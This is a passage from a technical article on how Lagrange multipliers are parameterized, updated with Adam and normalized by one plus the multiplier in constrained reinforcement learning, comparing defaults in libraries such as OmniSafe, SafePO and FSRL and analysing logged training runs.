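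Adam takes steps of similar size however large the violation is, so counting steps is easier than adding up violations. Suppose the softplus parameter u moves by 0.05 per step. In 200 steps with the constraint satisfied, u can drift from 0 to −10, where λ is 0.000045. Returning to λ = 1 means raising u to 0.54, which takes 211 steps. λ stays below 0.1 for the first 155 of them, so an agent that discovers a rewarding but unsafe behaviour during that time would face almost no penalty.

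A lower bound on u solves most of this problem. With a bound of −3, λ never falls below 0.049 and needs 71 steps to rise from there to 1. However, the bound leaves a small permanent penalty in tasks where the constraint does not bind.

When Adam updates u using the chain-rule gradient, u drifts more slowly than in this example because Adam divides each shrinking gradient by an average that still includes earlier, larger ones. The first recovery steps are small for the same reason.

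### Adam on a single number

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimizer for models with many parameters, where it gives each parameter its own step size. A multiplier is a single number, and programs such as OmniSafe give it only one gradient per epoch. Adam keeps two running averages, here written for a multiplier that the program stores directly:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

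Both start at zero, which biases them towards zero early on. At update t, Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t. If m̂ and v̂ are the corrected values, the step is

λ ← λ + η m̂/(√v̂ + 10⁻⁸),

and the program then sets any negative λ to zero. The constants 0.9 and 0.999 are the defaults, usually written β1 and β2.

At the first update, m is 0.1g, and the bias correction divides it by 0.1, which leaves g. Likewise, v̂ is g², so the step is ηg/|g|. This equals η if the agent exceeds the limit and −η if it is below the limit, whatever the size of the violation. The training logs in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) match this result for violations of 45 and 150. If the violation then stays constant, every later step is also η.

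Adam changes the meaning of the learning rate η from the change in λ per unit of violation, as under plain gradient steps, to roughly the change in λ per epoch. At η = 0.035, a violation of 200 raises λ by 7 under plain steps and by about 0.035 under Adam. An epoch with a large violation may therefore move λ no further than one with a small violation, which is why the summed-violation bound fails under Adam.

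Multiplying every violation by a constant doesn't change Adam's steps, because the constant cancels between m̂ and √v̂. Kingma and Ba list this invariance among the method's advantages. If all costs are divided by ten, a directly stored multiplier needs a tenfold increase in η under Adam, compared with a hundredfold increase under plain gradient ascent. A log-space multiplier under Adam needs no change in η when reward or cost units change, as long as λ0 scales with λ*.

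Adam's steps also shrink when the violations are mostly noise. With a true violation of 5 and a standard error of 11, √v̂ is about 12, and the average step is 41 percent of η. If the policy is exactly at the limit and only the noise remains, a typical step is 23 percent of η. At η = 0.035 that is 0.008, compared with about 0.4 for plain gradient steps.

How long λ takes to rise from 0.001 to 1 now depends on the distance to cover in the stored number. If every step equals η = 0.035:

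- a directly stored λ has to rise by 0.999, which takes 29 epochs;
- a log-space u has to rise from −6.91 to 0, which takes 198 epochs;
- a softplus u has to rise from −6.91 to 0.54, which takes 213 epochs.

The last two would take about 60 percent of a 333-epoch run. The count is exact for a steady violation if the loss is linear in u. With the chain rule, Adam's gradient is g times dλ/du, which grows as λ rises. The average m̂ covers roughly the last ten gradients, while v̂ includes many older, smaller ones, so the ratio m̂/√v̂ rises above 1 and the steps exceed η. For a steady violation, Adam's formulas then give about 120 epochs in log-space and about 127 with softplus. As λ falls, the gradients shrink and the steps are smaller than η, so with the chain rule λ rises faster than it falls.

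With plain gradient descent, parameterizations that update λ through the chain rule barely move for about 720 epochs because a tiny factor multiplies their gradients. Adam cancels most of that factor, so they move sooner. But it slows a directly stored λ, which needs 29 epochs instead of one.

Adam also limits how much a directly stored multiplier can change during training. Steps of 0.035 add up to 11.7 over 333 epochs, so the multiplier could not reach λ* = 50. In log-space, the same steps would take λ from 0.001 to 50 in 310 epochs. The two forms reach a target of about 9 equally fast, and log-space is faster for higher targets.

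*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a much smaller Adam learning rate for the multiplier, starting at 0.00005 and falling linearly to zero. At the initial rate, a softplus parameter would need about 10,800 steps to move λ from 0.69 to 1. Whether this is slow depends on how many updates the program makes per batch of data.

Adam can take steps larger than η, within limits. Kingma and Ba consider a gradient that was zero at every earlier step, and with the default settings their formula gives a step of about 3.2η. A long series of gradients that each grow by 11 percent would give even larger steps, about 7.3η. Bias correction lowers the 3.2η figure when there have been few updates. At update 333, a sudden violation after only zero gradients produces a step of 1.7η, or 0.06 at η = 0.035. If an agent learns a dangerous new behaviour late in training, as Achiam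 and colleagues' robot did when it learned to run, Adam raises the penalty by a few hundredths per epoch, however large the violation.

### Delays and outliers in Adam's averages

Because m averages past violations, λ can keep rising after the agent has become safe. Suppose the violation has been +40 for a long time and then switches to −40, with a cost limit high enough to make −40 possible. After k epochs at −40, m is 40 × (2 × 0.9^k − 1). This stays positive through k = 6, so λ rises for six more epochs before it starts to fall. At η = 0.035, the extra rise is about 0.085, and λ returns to its pre-switch value about 14 epochs after the switch.

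The delay is longer if the agent ends up only slightly below the limit. If the violation goes from +40 to −10, λ rises for 15 more epochs. The average would have more time to adjust if the agent's cost fell gradually.

The same average makes a projected multiplier slower to leave zero. The projection resets λ but does not change m, which stays negative while the agent is safe. If the violation has been −20 for a long time and then jumps to +40, m turns positive only at the fourth epoch, and λ stays at zero until then. This delay is a mild form of windup, but unlike the softplus drift, it does not keep growing while the agent stays safe.

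Sohrabi and colleagues explain why averaging past gradients is a poor fit for multipliers. Optimizers that do this are said to use momentum, and they often speed up ordinary minimization. For a multiplier, the paper proves that momentum is equivalent to a controller that adds up past violations and also responds to a running average of recent ones, but with a negative weight. The multiplier then rises more strongly when the violation is improving and more weakly when it is getting worse. In Adam's case, if √v̂ is roughly constant, the steps add up to

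λ = λ0 + (η/√v̂)(sum of violations − 9m).

While the agent exceeds the limit, λ is therefore about nine epochs behind the running total. Momentum reduces damping and adds delay to an update that already lags behind cost, so it works against the remedy of Stooke and colleagues, which gives the current violation a positive weight.

In one experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier with 70 constraints whose correct multipliers they could compute, and tuned each optimizer by grid search. Adam's multipliers oscillated and did not converge to the correct values. Plain gradient steps and momentum, whether positive or negative, also failed to reach those values. The classifiers still reached perfect accuracy whenever training did not diverge, so wrong multipliers did not necessarily harm accuracy.

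A second experiment is more favourable to Adam. The task was to train an image classifier while keeping at most 30 percent of its prunable parts active. Adam, plain gradient steps and momentum all overshot and left the network too sparse at first. The network recovered most with Adam, whose multiplier fell quickly once the constraint was met. This is probably because the constraint is a proportion, so violations are smaller than 1 and Adam's normalization enlarges the steps instead of shrinking them. Training also took about 78,000 gradient steps. If the multiplier moves at every step, a delay of seven updates is negligible, whereas the same delay takes up 2 percent of a run with 333 updates.

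The other average, v, makes Adam sensitive to early outliers. With β2 = 0.999 it covers about a thousand updates, more than a typical Safety Gym run contains, so the corrected value v̂ is close to the plain average of all squared violations since the start. Suppose the violation is 400 in the first epoch and 40 in every later one. The first step is η as usual. The steps then shrink to 46 percent of η by about epoch 15 and recover only to 59 percent by epoch 50 and 72 percent by epoch 100. A directly stored λ therefore needs about 54 epochs to get from 0.001 to 1, compared with 29 without the outlier.

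This pattern is plausible in safe reinforcement learning, because an untrained agent may have accidents that it soon learns to avoid. The largest violations then come first and weaken the multiplier's response to the moderate ones that follow. Both effects depend on adjustable settings. With β1 = 0, the step always has the sign of the latest violation but is noisier. With β2 = 0.9, the weight of the first violation in v would fall by 90 percent in 22 epochs.

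### Which form suits which aim

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of these parameterizations in safe reinforcement learning. Spoor and colleagues describe the evidence on automatic multiplier updates in general as limited. The closest experiments, by Sohrabi and colleagues, are in supervised learning and vary the optimizer but not the parameterization. Any advice on which form to choose therefore rests on the arithmetic above. A direct comparison would have to tune η separately for each form, since a shared value of 0.035 corresponds to 29 epochs for one form and 213 for another.

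The projected update is the natural choice when the constraint may not bind or the multiplier should start at zero. With plain gradient steps, it also responds fastest to a large violation. However, η must be scaled to the units of reward and cost, and a value suited to violations of 10 can produce very large penalties at violations of 500.

Log-space is the better choice when even the order of magnitude of λ* is unknown, provided the program uses Adam or the multiplicative update. The multiplier should start from a plausible guess instead of an arbitrary small value such as 0.001. From λ0 = 1, steps of 0.035 in log-space reach either 0.1 or 10 in 66 epochs. Under Adam, a directly stored multiplier taking steps of the same size would reach 0.1 in 26 epochs but need 258 to reach 10.

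Softplus keeps λ positive without the risk of explosive growth, so it suits tasks where λ is likely to become large. When λ is small, softplus is as slow as log-space, so it needs a starting value of a few tenths or more. It also needs a lower bound on u if the agent may stay below the limit for long periods. Plain gradient steps with the chain rule work poorly with a small λ0 in both parameterizations.

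If the main aim is to reduce early violation, the starting value matters more under Adam than under plain gradient steps. With a violation of 40 and η = 0.035, a plain step adds 1.4 to λ in the first epoch, so starting at 0.001 or 0.5 makes little difference. Under Adam, λ takes 29 epochs to reach 1 from 0.001, and starting at 0.5 saves 14 of them.

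## Dividing the objective by one plus the multiplier

However a program represents λ, it then has to use it in the policy update. The cost term in the plain objective J_R − λJ_C grows in proportion to λ, so a multiplier of 99 makes it 99 times as large as a multiplier of 1 does. Many programs therefore divide the whole expression by 1 + λ and train the policy on the normalized objective

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).

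For any fixed λ, the divisor is a positive constant. It scales every policy's score by the same factor, so the best policy and λ* stay the same.

The division turns the objective into a weighted average of return and negative cost. Return has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ):

| λ | Weight on return | Weight on cost | Rise in cost weight per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 |
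| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 0.0001 |

The last column is the derivative of the cost weight, 1/(1 + λ)². Raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts half of the total weight to cost, while raising it from 9 to 99 shifts only 9 percent.

### Why programs divide

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ because a large λ can otherwise make the policy updates so large that learning becomes unstable. Suppose the reward and cost gradients both have length 1 and are at right angles. The gradient of the undivided objective then has length 1 at λ = 0 and about 9.1 at λ = 9. After the division, its length stays between 0.71 and 1 for every λ.

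*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already reweighted reward and cost for a related reason. It minimizes cost subject to a minimum reward, so the multiplier initially applies only to the reward. Weighting both terms instead keeps the combined value estimate bounded, because a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of its two parts in magnitude.

In code, the division takes one line. OmniSafe computes the combined advantage for PPO-Lagrangian as

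A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

In Bista's textbook example with λ = 2, dividing by 1 + λ reduces the combined advantage from 1.4 to 0.47 but keeps its sign. The division doesn't affect the reward and cost critics, because neither prediction involves λ. Stooke and colleagues chose separate critics because λ may change rapidly, which would keep changing the targets of a single combined critic.

The multiplier's update must also leave out the division. The normalized Lagrangian (J_R − λg)/(1 + λ) has the derivative −(J_R + g)/(1 + λ)² with respect to λ, so minimizing it over λ would raise λ whenever J_R + g, the return plus the violation, was positive. For an agent with a return of 20, a cost of 15 and a cost limit of 25, J_R + g = 10, so λ would grow even though the cost is well below the limit. OmniSafe avoids this by updating λ from the raw episode cost.

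### Slower learning at large multipliers

If the policy takes plain gradient steps, the division halves the reward gradient at λ = 1 and cuts it to a tenth at λ = 9. It also limits how strongly the penalty can push cost down, because the weight on the cost gradient can never exceed 1. Raising λ from 1 to 9 increases that weight only from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas without the division it would rise from 1 to 9.

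An agent whose cost is far above the limit may therefore reduce it more slowly, while λ keeps rising at the usual rate. This can prolong early violation only once λ has become large, because the division has almost no effect at a starting value of 0.001.

The spring equation from the theory section shows what happens near the solution. The policy's equation becomes

x′ = (−a(x − x_u) − λ)/(1 + λ),

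and the multiplier's equation stays λ′ = α(x − d). Close to the limit, friction and stiffness both shrink by the factor 1 + λ*:

x″ + [a/(1 + λ*)]x′ + [α/(1 + λ*)](x − d) = 0.

Critical damping now occurs at α = a²/(4(1 + λ*)) instead of a²/4. For a = 1 and λ* = 3, that lowers the threshold for oscillation from 0.25 to 0.0625. At α = 0.25, the undivided system settles without oscillating. The divided system oscillates, with each swing about 16 percent as large as the one before, and settles at a quarter of the rate. To keep the same damping, a designer who adds the division would have to divide the multiplier's learning rate by 1 + λ*.

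Return can also be slow to recover after λ overshoots. Suppose λ* is 1 but λ has climbed to 9, so that return has a weight of 10 percent instead of 50 percent. If Adam lowers λ by 0.035 per epoch, λ takes 229 epochs to fall to 1. Halfway through, λ is 5 and the weight on return is only 17 percent. Plain multiplier steps with η = 0.035 and a cost limit of 25 would bring λ down to 1 within ten epochs at zero cost.

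The division causes only part of this delay, by shortening the steps. With or without it, cost counts nine times as much as it should relative to return until λ comes down.

The cost weight λ/(1 + λ) also helps explain why very fast multipliers reduced return in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.1 on a four-legged robot, this weight jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, and the researchers attribute the lower return to these jumps. When the weight is near 1, the reward gradient almost disappears from the update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an added proportional term (part of the PID control discussed later), the weight stayed relatively steady and the robot could learn from reward in every iteration.

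Stooke and colleagues suggest adjusting the cost weight directly, as a number between 0 and 1, but leave experiments to future work. Equal steps in the weight change λ by very different amounts. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.8 takes λ from 9 to 4, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 takes λ from 1 to 0.67. Direct adjustment would therefore bring λ down faster after a large overshoot.

### How the policy's optimizer responds

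Whether the division changes anything depends on how the program turns a gradient into a policy step. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, fixes the size of the step in advance. It measures size by the KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies assign the same action probabilities and grows as they differ. For a gradient b, a KL limit δ and a matrix F that describes how parameter changes affect the policy, the step is

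√(2δ/(bᵀF⁻¹b)) F⁻¹b.

Dividing b by 1 + λ divides both F⁻¹b and the step size's denominator, √(bᵀF⁻¹b), by 1 + λ, so the factor cancels. A Lagrangian version of TRPO therefore takes the same step with or without the division.

With a KL penalty, dividing the objective by 1 + λ shortens the step. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes a variant of PPO that subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective instead of limiting the divergence. If that multiple is fixed at κ, the best small step is F⁻¹b/κ, which shrinks in proportion to b. At λ = 9, the division therefore divides the step by 10 and its KL divergence by 100. However, the variant adjusts κ during training, which would gradually undo the change.

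The more common form of PPO clips probability ratios. Whether clipping affects a sample depends on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, so rescaling the advantage does not change which samples are affected. At the start of an epoch, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, so clipping cannot limit the length of the first step, which depends on the optimizer.

Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so it largely cancels slow changes in the scale of the objective. In the setup of Spoor and colleagues, each epoch makes up to 20 passes over 20,000 environment steps in batches of 1,024, or about 400 policy updates. Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand updates, or two and a half epochs. If λ rises from 1 to 1.035 in an epoch, 1/(1 + λ) changes by less than 2 percent, and Adam removes nearly all of the effect.

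Adam does not immediately cancel a sudden change in the gradient's scale. If a violation of 200 takes λ from 0 to 7 in one plain step, as in the earlier example, the policy gradient without the division could become eight times as large at once. If the gradient is otherwise steady, the policy steps computed from Adam's formulas peak at about 4.8 times their usual length after 19 updates and are still 1.7 times their usual length after 400. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents most of this increase.

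With Adam, the division also helps when λ falls again. Without it, the gradient shrinks while Adam's average still contains the earlier, larger values, so the policy takes shorter steps. If the gradient drops to an eighth of its long-run size, the steps are still only about 20 percent of their usual length a thousand updates later. The division can therefore speed up the recovery of return after an overshoot, although it slows recovery under plain gradient steps.

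Many programs also end an epoch's policy updates once the KL divergence exceeds a target, as a further safeguard. OmniSafe checks the divergence only after a complete pass over the data. With Spoor and colleagues' batch size, a pass contains about 20 updates, so the surge in Adam's steps can peak before the first check.

The division also affects gradient-norm clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length. OmniSafe clips after dividing the advantage and before the optimizer step. With a maximum of 0.5 and λ = 9, a gradient that would have length 3 without the division is clipped to 0.5, while the divided gradient has length 0.3 and is not clipped. If the gradient exceeds the maximum even after the division, clipping reduces it to the same length as the undivided one, so the division has no effect.

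FSRL, another open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, can clip the gradients of the policy and the critics together, though this option is off by default. When it is on, a large policy gradient also shrinks the critics' updates. For example, if the policy gradient has length 10, the critics' gradient has length 1 and the maximum combined length is 0.5, clipping reduces the critics' gradient to 0.05. If dividing by one plus the multiplier first reduces the policy gradient to 1, the critics' gradient is clipped only to 0.35. Adam makes up for part of this difference if the difference persists.

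OmniSafe's PPO code adds an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, after dividing the objective by 1 + λ, so the bonus gains influence as λ grows. At λ = 9, a bonus coefficient of 0.01 has the same relative weight as a coefficient of 0.1 in the undivided objective. A large multiplier therefore also encourages random behaviour. OmniSafe's tutorial instead divides the whole loss, including the bonus, which keeps the bonus's relative weight unchanged. Spoor and colleagues set the coefficient to zero, so their results do not depend on this choice.

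A KL penalty outside the division gains relative weight in the same way. Safe RLHF, a method for fine-tuning language models, splits its KL term between reward and cost so that the term's weight stays constant.

### Standardized advantages change the meaning of λ

Programs often standardize the advantages before combining them, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has little effect on the balance between reward and cost, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the multiplier the task requires.

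OmniSafe has an option that standardizes the reward advantages. Its option for the cost advantages only subtracts the mean, although the documentation describes full standardization for both. FSRL standardizes both by default. The table ignores the means and shows the multiplier each form needs to reproduce the same trade-off when λ* = 0.2 in raw units and the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages are σ_R = 0.5 and σ_C = 4.

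| Standardized advantages | Combined advantage before division | Multiplier needed | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A_R − λA_C | 0.2 | 17% |
| Reward only (OmniSafe) | A_R/σ_R − λA_C | 0.4 | 29% |
| Both (FSRL) | A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C | 1.6 | 62% |

All three rows favour the same actions, so neither λ nor the cost weight is comparable between programs that standardize differently. The choice of form also affects early violation. If the multiplier starts at zero and takes plain steps with the same η, it reaches its target in the last row after eight times as much total violation as in the first.

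Standardizing the reward advantages removes one of the unit problems described earlier. If all rewards become ten times larger, λ* and σ_R both grow tenfold, and the multiplier needed in the last two rows does not change. Dividing all costs by ten raises the multiplier needed in the second row tenfold but does not change the one needed in the third. Even there, η still has to rise tenfold under plain steps, because the multiplier's update uses the raw violation.

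The drawback of standardizing both advantages is that the multiplier needed for the same trade-off changes during training. If an agent learns to avoid most hazards and σ_C falls from 4 to 0.4, the multiplier it needs falls from 1.6 to 0.16, so a multiplier that stays at 1.6 is ten times too large. When costs are very rare, dividing by a tiny σ_C also magnifies the cost critic's random errors.

Stooke and colleagues handle differences in scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Reward and cost then have equal influence at λ = 1, and the total gradient can never be longer than the reward gradient. When they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in a simple navigation task, the learning curves were nearly identical with the rescaling but differed dramatically without it. They note that rescaling makes λ0 = 1 an obvious starting value, although they kept λ0 =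 0. They also tried setting the scale by how far each gradient would move the policy in KL divergence, which worked but gave less uniform results.

The order of operations also matters, because any division by 1 + λ cancels out if a program combines reward and cost before standardizing the result. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead standardizes reward and cost separately within each group of outputs sampled for the same query, then weights them by the multipliers.

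Combining reward and cost first would make the influence of cost depend on the group. Each cost in the paper is 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. In a group of ten outputs, the standard deviation of such a cost is 0.3 if one output shows the behaviour and 0.5 if five do. With the same λ and the same spread of rewards, cost would have 1.7 times as much influence in the second group as in the first.

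### The missing ablation

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes only the division by 1 + λ to measure its effect. Stooke and colleagues used the division in both their Lagrangian baselines and their new method, so their comparisons cannot isolate its effect. Spoor and colleagues used it in every run, together with the gradient scaling. With the division, their fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 correspond to cost weights from 9 to 91 percent.

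The closest experiment is in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains video game characters with soft actor-critic. It computes its weights with a softmax over one raw parameter per constraint and a constant for the main task. With a single constraint, this is the same as using a log-space multiplier λ and dividing the objective by 1 + λ. If the raw parameter is z and the constant is c, then λ = e^(z − c), and the softmax gives cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ).

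The researchers tested the normalization by giving an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. Without normalization, the multiplier kept growing, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Both the multiplier and the critic's loss stayed bounded when normalization was used.

This result supports normalization in an extreme case. An impossible constraint has no finite λ*, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the constraint remains. The multiplier was updated once every 2,000 steps, so it made 3,750 updates in the wrong direction for the task that followed. In a feasible task, λ would normally stop rising much earlier.

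The paper attributes the collapse to ever larger policy updates, but its policy used Adam, which should have cancelled most of an increase this gradual. The policy was due for an update every 200 steps, so a thousand updates covered only 200,000 of the 7.5 million steps. The entropy bonus could also explain the collapse. Soft actor-critic adds this bonus outside the weighted terms, so a growing λ makes it relatively weaker and the policy can become almost deterministic. The logarithms of its action probabilities can then become very large, and they enter the critics' training targets. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

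Normalization also has a drawback when there are many constraints. The weight on the main task becomes 1/(1 + the sum of all multipliers), so with five multipliers of 1 it is about 17 percent. With five constraints, the paper's agent learned to satisfy all of them but failed at its main task of reaching a goal. The researchers then added a constraint that the agent must reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes, and used that constraint's weight for the ordinary reward whenever it was larger than the reward's own weight. The agent then learned the main task much faster and also satisfied the constraints. Since all of these runs used normalized multipliers, they do not show how much of the original failure came from normalization and how much from the difficulty of the constraints.

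A direct test would need little new code, since FSRL controls the division with a single setting that is on by default. It would have to cover more than one policy optimizer, because plain gradient steps and Adam should respond differently.

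## Default settings in safe RL code and what logged runs show

Anyone who trains PPO-Lagrangian with an existing library inherits its default starting value, learning rate and update rule for the multiplier. These defaults differ widely between libraries. When the first-epoch violation is 40, one popular library raises λ by 0.035 and another raises it by 6.

### The Safety Gym baseline

Ray and colleagues introduced PPO-Lagrangian in 2019 as a baseline for Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs per task. To average over tasks, they divided each run's final return by the return of ordinary PPO on the same task, and its excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. A score of 1 therefore means "the same as PPO without any constraint":

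| Tasks | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot (6) | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
| Car robot (6) | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.238 |
| Four-legged robot (6) | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The low average return comes partly from the four-legged robot, which earned nothing. Without the constraint, ordinary PPO taught this robot to walk and reach goals. A penalty that grows before a robot can walk might stop it from learning to, but the benchmark includes no runs with other multiplier settings to test this. The robot's multiplier was updated about 1,667 times over 100 million steps, once per 60,000-step epoch, compared with 333 times for the simpler robots.

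The violation score is zero for any cost at or below the limit, so a run that ends far below the limit because λ is too high scores the same as one that ends exactly at the limit. Only the low return distinguishes the first run from the second.

Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm until performance was reasonable, and they caution against reading the results as the best each class can do. Their hyperparameter list includes network sizes, batch sizes and the cost limit, but no starting value or learning rate for the multiplier. OpenAI released the code separately as Safety Starter Agents, which it announced in *Safety Gym*. That code reportedly uses a softplus multiplier with a starting value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. If the policy's objective is normalized, a starting value of 1 gives cost half the total weight from the first update. The libraries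 below start the multiplier at or near zero.

The benchmark also reversed an earlier ranking. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty at every update, kept 78 percent of PPO's return but also 59 percent of its excess cost. Achiam and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, had found that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian baseline. The reversal may be due to how the multiplier was tuned, but the tasks also differed, and the benchmark left out a learned failure predictor that the earlier paper had used.

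### Defaults in current libraries

The documentation for SafePO, another open-source library, gives the values of its multiplier settings. OmniSafe's tutorial names the settings but doesn't give their values, so the OmniSafe values below come from runs by Tetteh and Fleming, who used version 0.5 and describe 0.035 as the default learning rate.

| | SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value λ0 | 0.001 | 0.001 or 0, depending on the run | 0 |
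| Update rule | Adam | Adam | PID controller |
| Learning rate or gains | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 |
| Upper cap on λ | none documented | none | none |
| Objective divided by 1 + λ | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 | 10 |

SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit presented in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reportedly starts the multiplier at 0 and uses a much lower learning rate of 0.00001. This rate is hard to compare with the others because SafeRL-Kit reuses stored experience and can therefore update far more often than once per epoch. Zhang and colleagues recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's, based on a sensitivity study covered in the next section. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, the multiplier's rate of 0.035 is instead more than 100 times the policy's rate of 0.0003. But the policy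 takes many steps per epoch and the multiplier only one, so the nominal rates do not show which moves faster.

FSRL calls its algorithm PPO-Lagrangian as well, although its multiplier follows a different rule. At each update it computes λ from three quantities: the current violation times 0.05, the running sum of violations times 0.0005, and any increase in the violation since the last update times 0.1. The sum and the result cannot fall below zero. Before the first update, the stored previous violation is zero, so the whole first violation counts as an increase. A violation of 40 gives

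λ = 0.05 × 40 + 0.0005 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.02.

If the violation is still 40 at the next update, the last term becomes zero and λ drops to 2.04. If cost then falls exactly to the limit, only the running sum of 80 contributes to λ, which drops to 0.04.

FSRL's default therefore reacts strongly to a new violation but removes a persistent one slowly. Suppose the task requires λ = 1. With cost at the limit, λ reaches 1 only when the running sum reaches 2,000. Until then, the current violation must supply the rest of λ, so cost first settles about 20 above the limit, and this excess takes about 70 updates to halve. The starting value of λ hardly matters, because each update recomputes λ instead of adding to the old value.

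According to FSRL's code comments, setting the first and third gains to zero gives the standard Lagrangian update. With the default second gain, the multiplier would then grow very slowly. At a steady violation of 40, it would take 50 updates to reach 1, compared with one update for a plain step with η = 0.035.

### Plain steps in the documentation, Adam in the code

OmniSafe's tutorial gives the multiplier's formula as a plain projected update, but later lists a setting for the multiplier's optimizer, which the formula omits. Tetteh and Fleming report that this optimizer is Adam and warn that 0.035 is "an Adam learning rate, not an additive step size". SafePO's documentation names Adam as the optimizer.

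A code example in SafePO's documentation passes an episode cost of 50 to a new multiplier with a cost limit of 25. Adam raises λ from 0.001 to 0.036, while the formula in OmniSafe's tutorial would raise it to 0.876. After the division by 1 + λ, cost has 3.5 percent of the weight with Adam and 47 percent with OmniSafe's formula.

The line before the update formula in OmniSafe's tutorial is also wrong. It multiplies the Lagrangian by 1 − λ and omits the cost limit, so the update does not follow from it. Researchers who copy equations from documentation into a paper may therefore describe an algorithm they did not run.

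Caps can also differ between algorithms within a library. In Tetteh and Fleming's OmniSafe runs, λ had no upper cap in PPO-Lagrangian, a cap of 2 in two related algorithms, FOCOPS and CUP, and a cap of 100 in the PID version. The cap of 2 would rarely have mattered in these runs, because 50 steps of 0.035 add up to 1.75, but λ could easily reach it in a run of 500 epochs.

### Multiplier logs from 189 runs

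Tetteh and Fleming wanted to know whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, could warn a simulated car of collisions. During training, they used CLIP's scores both as a bonus added to the reward and as a small extra term added to the violation in the multiplier's update. To find out whether the extra term had any effect, they recomputed the multiplier's path from the logs with and without it.

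The recomputed values matched the logged ones to within 0.0000007, so the researchers had the update rule right. The logs cover 8,572 epochs from 189 runs. The extra term never exceeded 0.005, while the violation had a median size of 15.2, and removing the term changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. These runs therefore update the multiplier effectively as ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with Adam does, although the reward bonus did change what the policies learned.

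Two runs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, had first-epoch violations of 45.45 and 150.40. In both, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036, exactly as Adam's formula predicts for the first step. Plain gradient steps with the same learning rate would have added about 1.6 and 5.3, giving cost 61 and 84 percent of the weight in the normalized objective, compared with 3.5 percent under Adam. Adam therefore enforces the limit more slowly but leaves more weight on return.

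Later steps stayed close to the learning rate. In any one epoch, λ changed by less than 0.046 at η = 0.035 and by less than 0.082 at η = 0.07. These bounds are 1.3 and 1.2 times the learning rate, so the larger steps that Adam allows in theory did not occur.

The bounds also limit how fast the penalty can grow. Starting from 0.001 or less, λ takes at least 22 epochs to reach 1 at the default rate and at least 13 at the doubled rate. At the default rate, cost therefore had less than half of the weight for at least the first 21 epochs (420,000 steps), however unsafe the agent was. Most of the runs lasted 50 epochs (1 million steps). A multiplier that starts at 1, as the one in Safety Starter Agents reportedly does, would give cost half of the weight from the start.

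OmniSafe's example trains for 10 million steps with the same 20,000 steps per epoch, so λ could rise by 17.5 instead of 1.75. A default learning rate chosen for the longer run may raise λ too slowly in the shorter one.

Some of the logged runs look as if they ended too early. In FormulaOne, where a simulated race car drives on a walled track, three runs without a filter on the reward bonus finished with an average λ of 1.26, equivalent to 36 full upward steps out of 50. Their average cost in the last epoch was still 40.2, above the limit of 25. In three otherwise identical runs with the filter, λ ended at 0.66 and cost at 30.5. λ adds up past violations, so runs with more violations end with a larger λ, and the larger λ did not cause the higher cost.

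For the same reason, we cannot infer from the logs what another learning rate would have done. Recomputing λ without the CLIP term is valid because the term barely changes λ, so the policy would have trained under almost the same penalty. With η = 0.07, λ would have risen twice as fast, the policy would have changed in response, and the logged costs would no longer apply.

The cost estimate probably adds to the delay from Adam's averaging. Tetteh and Fleming's formula averages only the current epoch's episodes, but they describe OmniSafe's logged training cost as an average over the last 100 episodes, which is five epochs of data when episodes last 1,000 steps. The logged costs reproduce λ almost perfectly in the replay, so the multiplier update probably uses the longer average.

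### When the cost limit hardly matters

Adam's steps barely depend on the size of a steady violation, so the cost limit hardly affects how fast the multiplier grows while the agent's cost stays above the limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained FormulaOne agents with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Average costs over the last ten epochs were 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5, respectively, so lowering the limit from 35 to 15 lowered the average cost by only 4.

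A cost of 43 exceeds the limits of 15, 25 and 35 by 28, 18 and 8. Plain steps would raise λ 3.5 times as fast under the strictest limit as under the loosest, while Adam would raise it at nearly the same pace under all three. This could explain why the costs are so close, but the evidence is weak. The limits of 15 and 35 had one run each, and those runs scored images less often than the runs with a limit of 25.

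### The learning-rate sweep

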